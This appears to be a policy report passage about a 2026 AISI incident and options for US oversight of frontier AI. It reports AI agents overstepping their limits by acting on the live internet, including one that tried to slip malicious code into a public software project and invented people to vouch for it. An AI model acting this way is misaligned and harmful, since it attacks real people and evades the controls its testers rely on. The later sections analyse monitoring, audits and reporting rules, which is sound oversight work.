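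In August 2026 the institute published its *Incident Report* on the hacking test in which agents had exceeded their limits in 10 of 122 runs. It had set seven models a challenge on simulated networks, but in those 10 runs agents took 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and exceeded its limits in about a fifth of its runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A maintainer spotted the code and refused to approve it.

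The activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It stopped the tests within an hour. It found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases the activity had nearly succeeded, and that human vigilance rather than a technical barrier had prevented it from succeeding.

AISI's longer technical report lists five possible causes, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and AISI has acknowledged that it was responsible for several of them. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. Faulty instructions also led some agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, though others misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had earlier judged open internet access an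 acceptable risk and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

This was a serious failure for a body that handles some of the most capable models in the world, but it is weak evidence against foreign testers in particular. No model was stolen, and the agents did not attack AISI's systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face from an American company's evaluation the same month. An American tester that gave the same models the same freedom would have run a similar risk.

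AISI has since said that its staff must justify internet access for each test and that it is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It also planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

Even a careful extra tester adds some risk, which Washington has to weigh against what the tester finds. The July incident exposed a weakness in AISI's security, but it also revealed that Mythos 5 would deceive strangers without being told to, and AISI used what it had learned from such incidents in its test of Astra. AISI lists GitHub, other affected parties, Anthropic and OpenAI among those it contacted, but mentions no American officials. It is not public whether any American officials heard about the incident before AISI published its account.

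### Alternatives to depending on AISI

Lawmakers, researchers and the White House have suggested other ways to learn about frontier models. They differ in what they would reveal and to whom:

| Proposal | Knowledge of finished models | Knowledge of training | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statutory, better-funded CAISI | Yes | Little, unless companies must report incidents | CAISI |
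| Mutual recognition of tests | Yes | No | The participating institutes |
| Restored reporting of training runs | Only companies' own test results | Yes | The Commerce Department |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Yes | Probably | The company's board |

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law. The House science committee approved it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year, twice CAISI's present budget but only about a quarter of AISI's. Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would require. *The Great American AI Act*, a draft he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year from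 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to provide any authorised money in its annual spending bills.

A Senate bill would also establish CAISI in law and make it easier for the government to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, suggests putting CAISI's funding into legislation that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, because Trump would find it hard to veto.

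More money would let CAISI test more models, including their biological safeguards, without waiting for AISI, but it would not by itself reveal what happens during training. The Trahan and Obernolte draft comes closest to doing that, because it would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. Depending on the definition, these might include an agent getting past its restrictions during a training run. But the draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, so the federal government might gain these reports and lose information that state rules could provide.

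Under mutual recognition, CAISI and AISI would each accept tests that the other had carried out to an agreed standard. Several proposals would move partway towards this. In 2024 Belfield imagined the International Network growing into an agency that would harmonise national rules and monitor whether countries followed them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in China and Britain, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence that others can review. The Senate bill and the Great American AI Act would create coalitions with friendly governments on standards, but largely or wholly exclude China.

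Before institutes could recognize each other's tests, they would have to agree on method, since AISI and CAISI once scored the same public model more than nine points apart. They would also have to show each other their work, and AISI could hardly accept the result of a classified NSA benchmark it had never seen. Reliable foreign tests may be scarce. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions. Mutual recognition would save developers some effort, but it would increase American dependence, because CAISI would no longer run the tests it accepted from abroad.

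Restoring the duty to report large training runs would tell officials what companies planned to train and how well they guarded it. Belfield wanted to build on that duty, perhaps by later requiring companies to argue in writing, before a run began, that it was acceptably safe, and to describe the abilities they expected and how they would test for them. Auditors could also check for secret runs without seeing the content of a chip's work. They would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with undeclared training.

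Such a law would be hard to pass over Trump's objections. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and according to Lau and colleagues Democrats will have 56 and at least 259. Congressional committees can also demand answers from the companies directly, which doesn't require the president's signature. Wiblin wants Congress to question OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under oath about which models they are training and how much computing power they are using. The answers would soon be out of date.

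The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on the companies and their auditors. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains its four layers:

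1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and other controls work, and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

Internal audit would be new for parts of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers and gave seven of them 0% for internal audit. The scores covered only written commitments, so some companies may have done more in practice.

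CNA (2026) reported that officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and set dates. By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and its board committee "will aim" to have met. Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor and negotiate serious access to training records, so companies may well turn to organisations they already know, such as the private assessors at OpenAI.

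An auditor who checks how a company monitors training would probably have to examine the training itself, and could learn things that government testers have not. But the auditor's reports go to the company's board, and the accord as described gives officials no right to see them. The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so even if officials obtained the reports, they might struggle to compare companies' results.

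Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to make such audits more trustworthy. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies and wait a set period before moving between audit and industry jobs. A supervisory body with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also think regulators should receive the full report in some cases. The accord allows for its measures to become law later, and lawmakers could then require companies to send their auditors' findings on training to CAISI.
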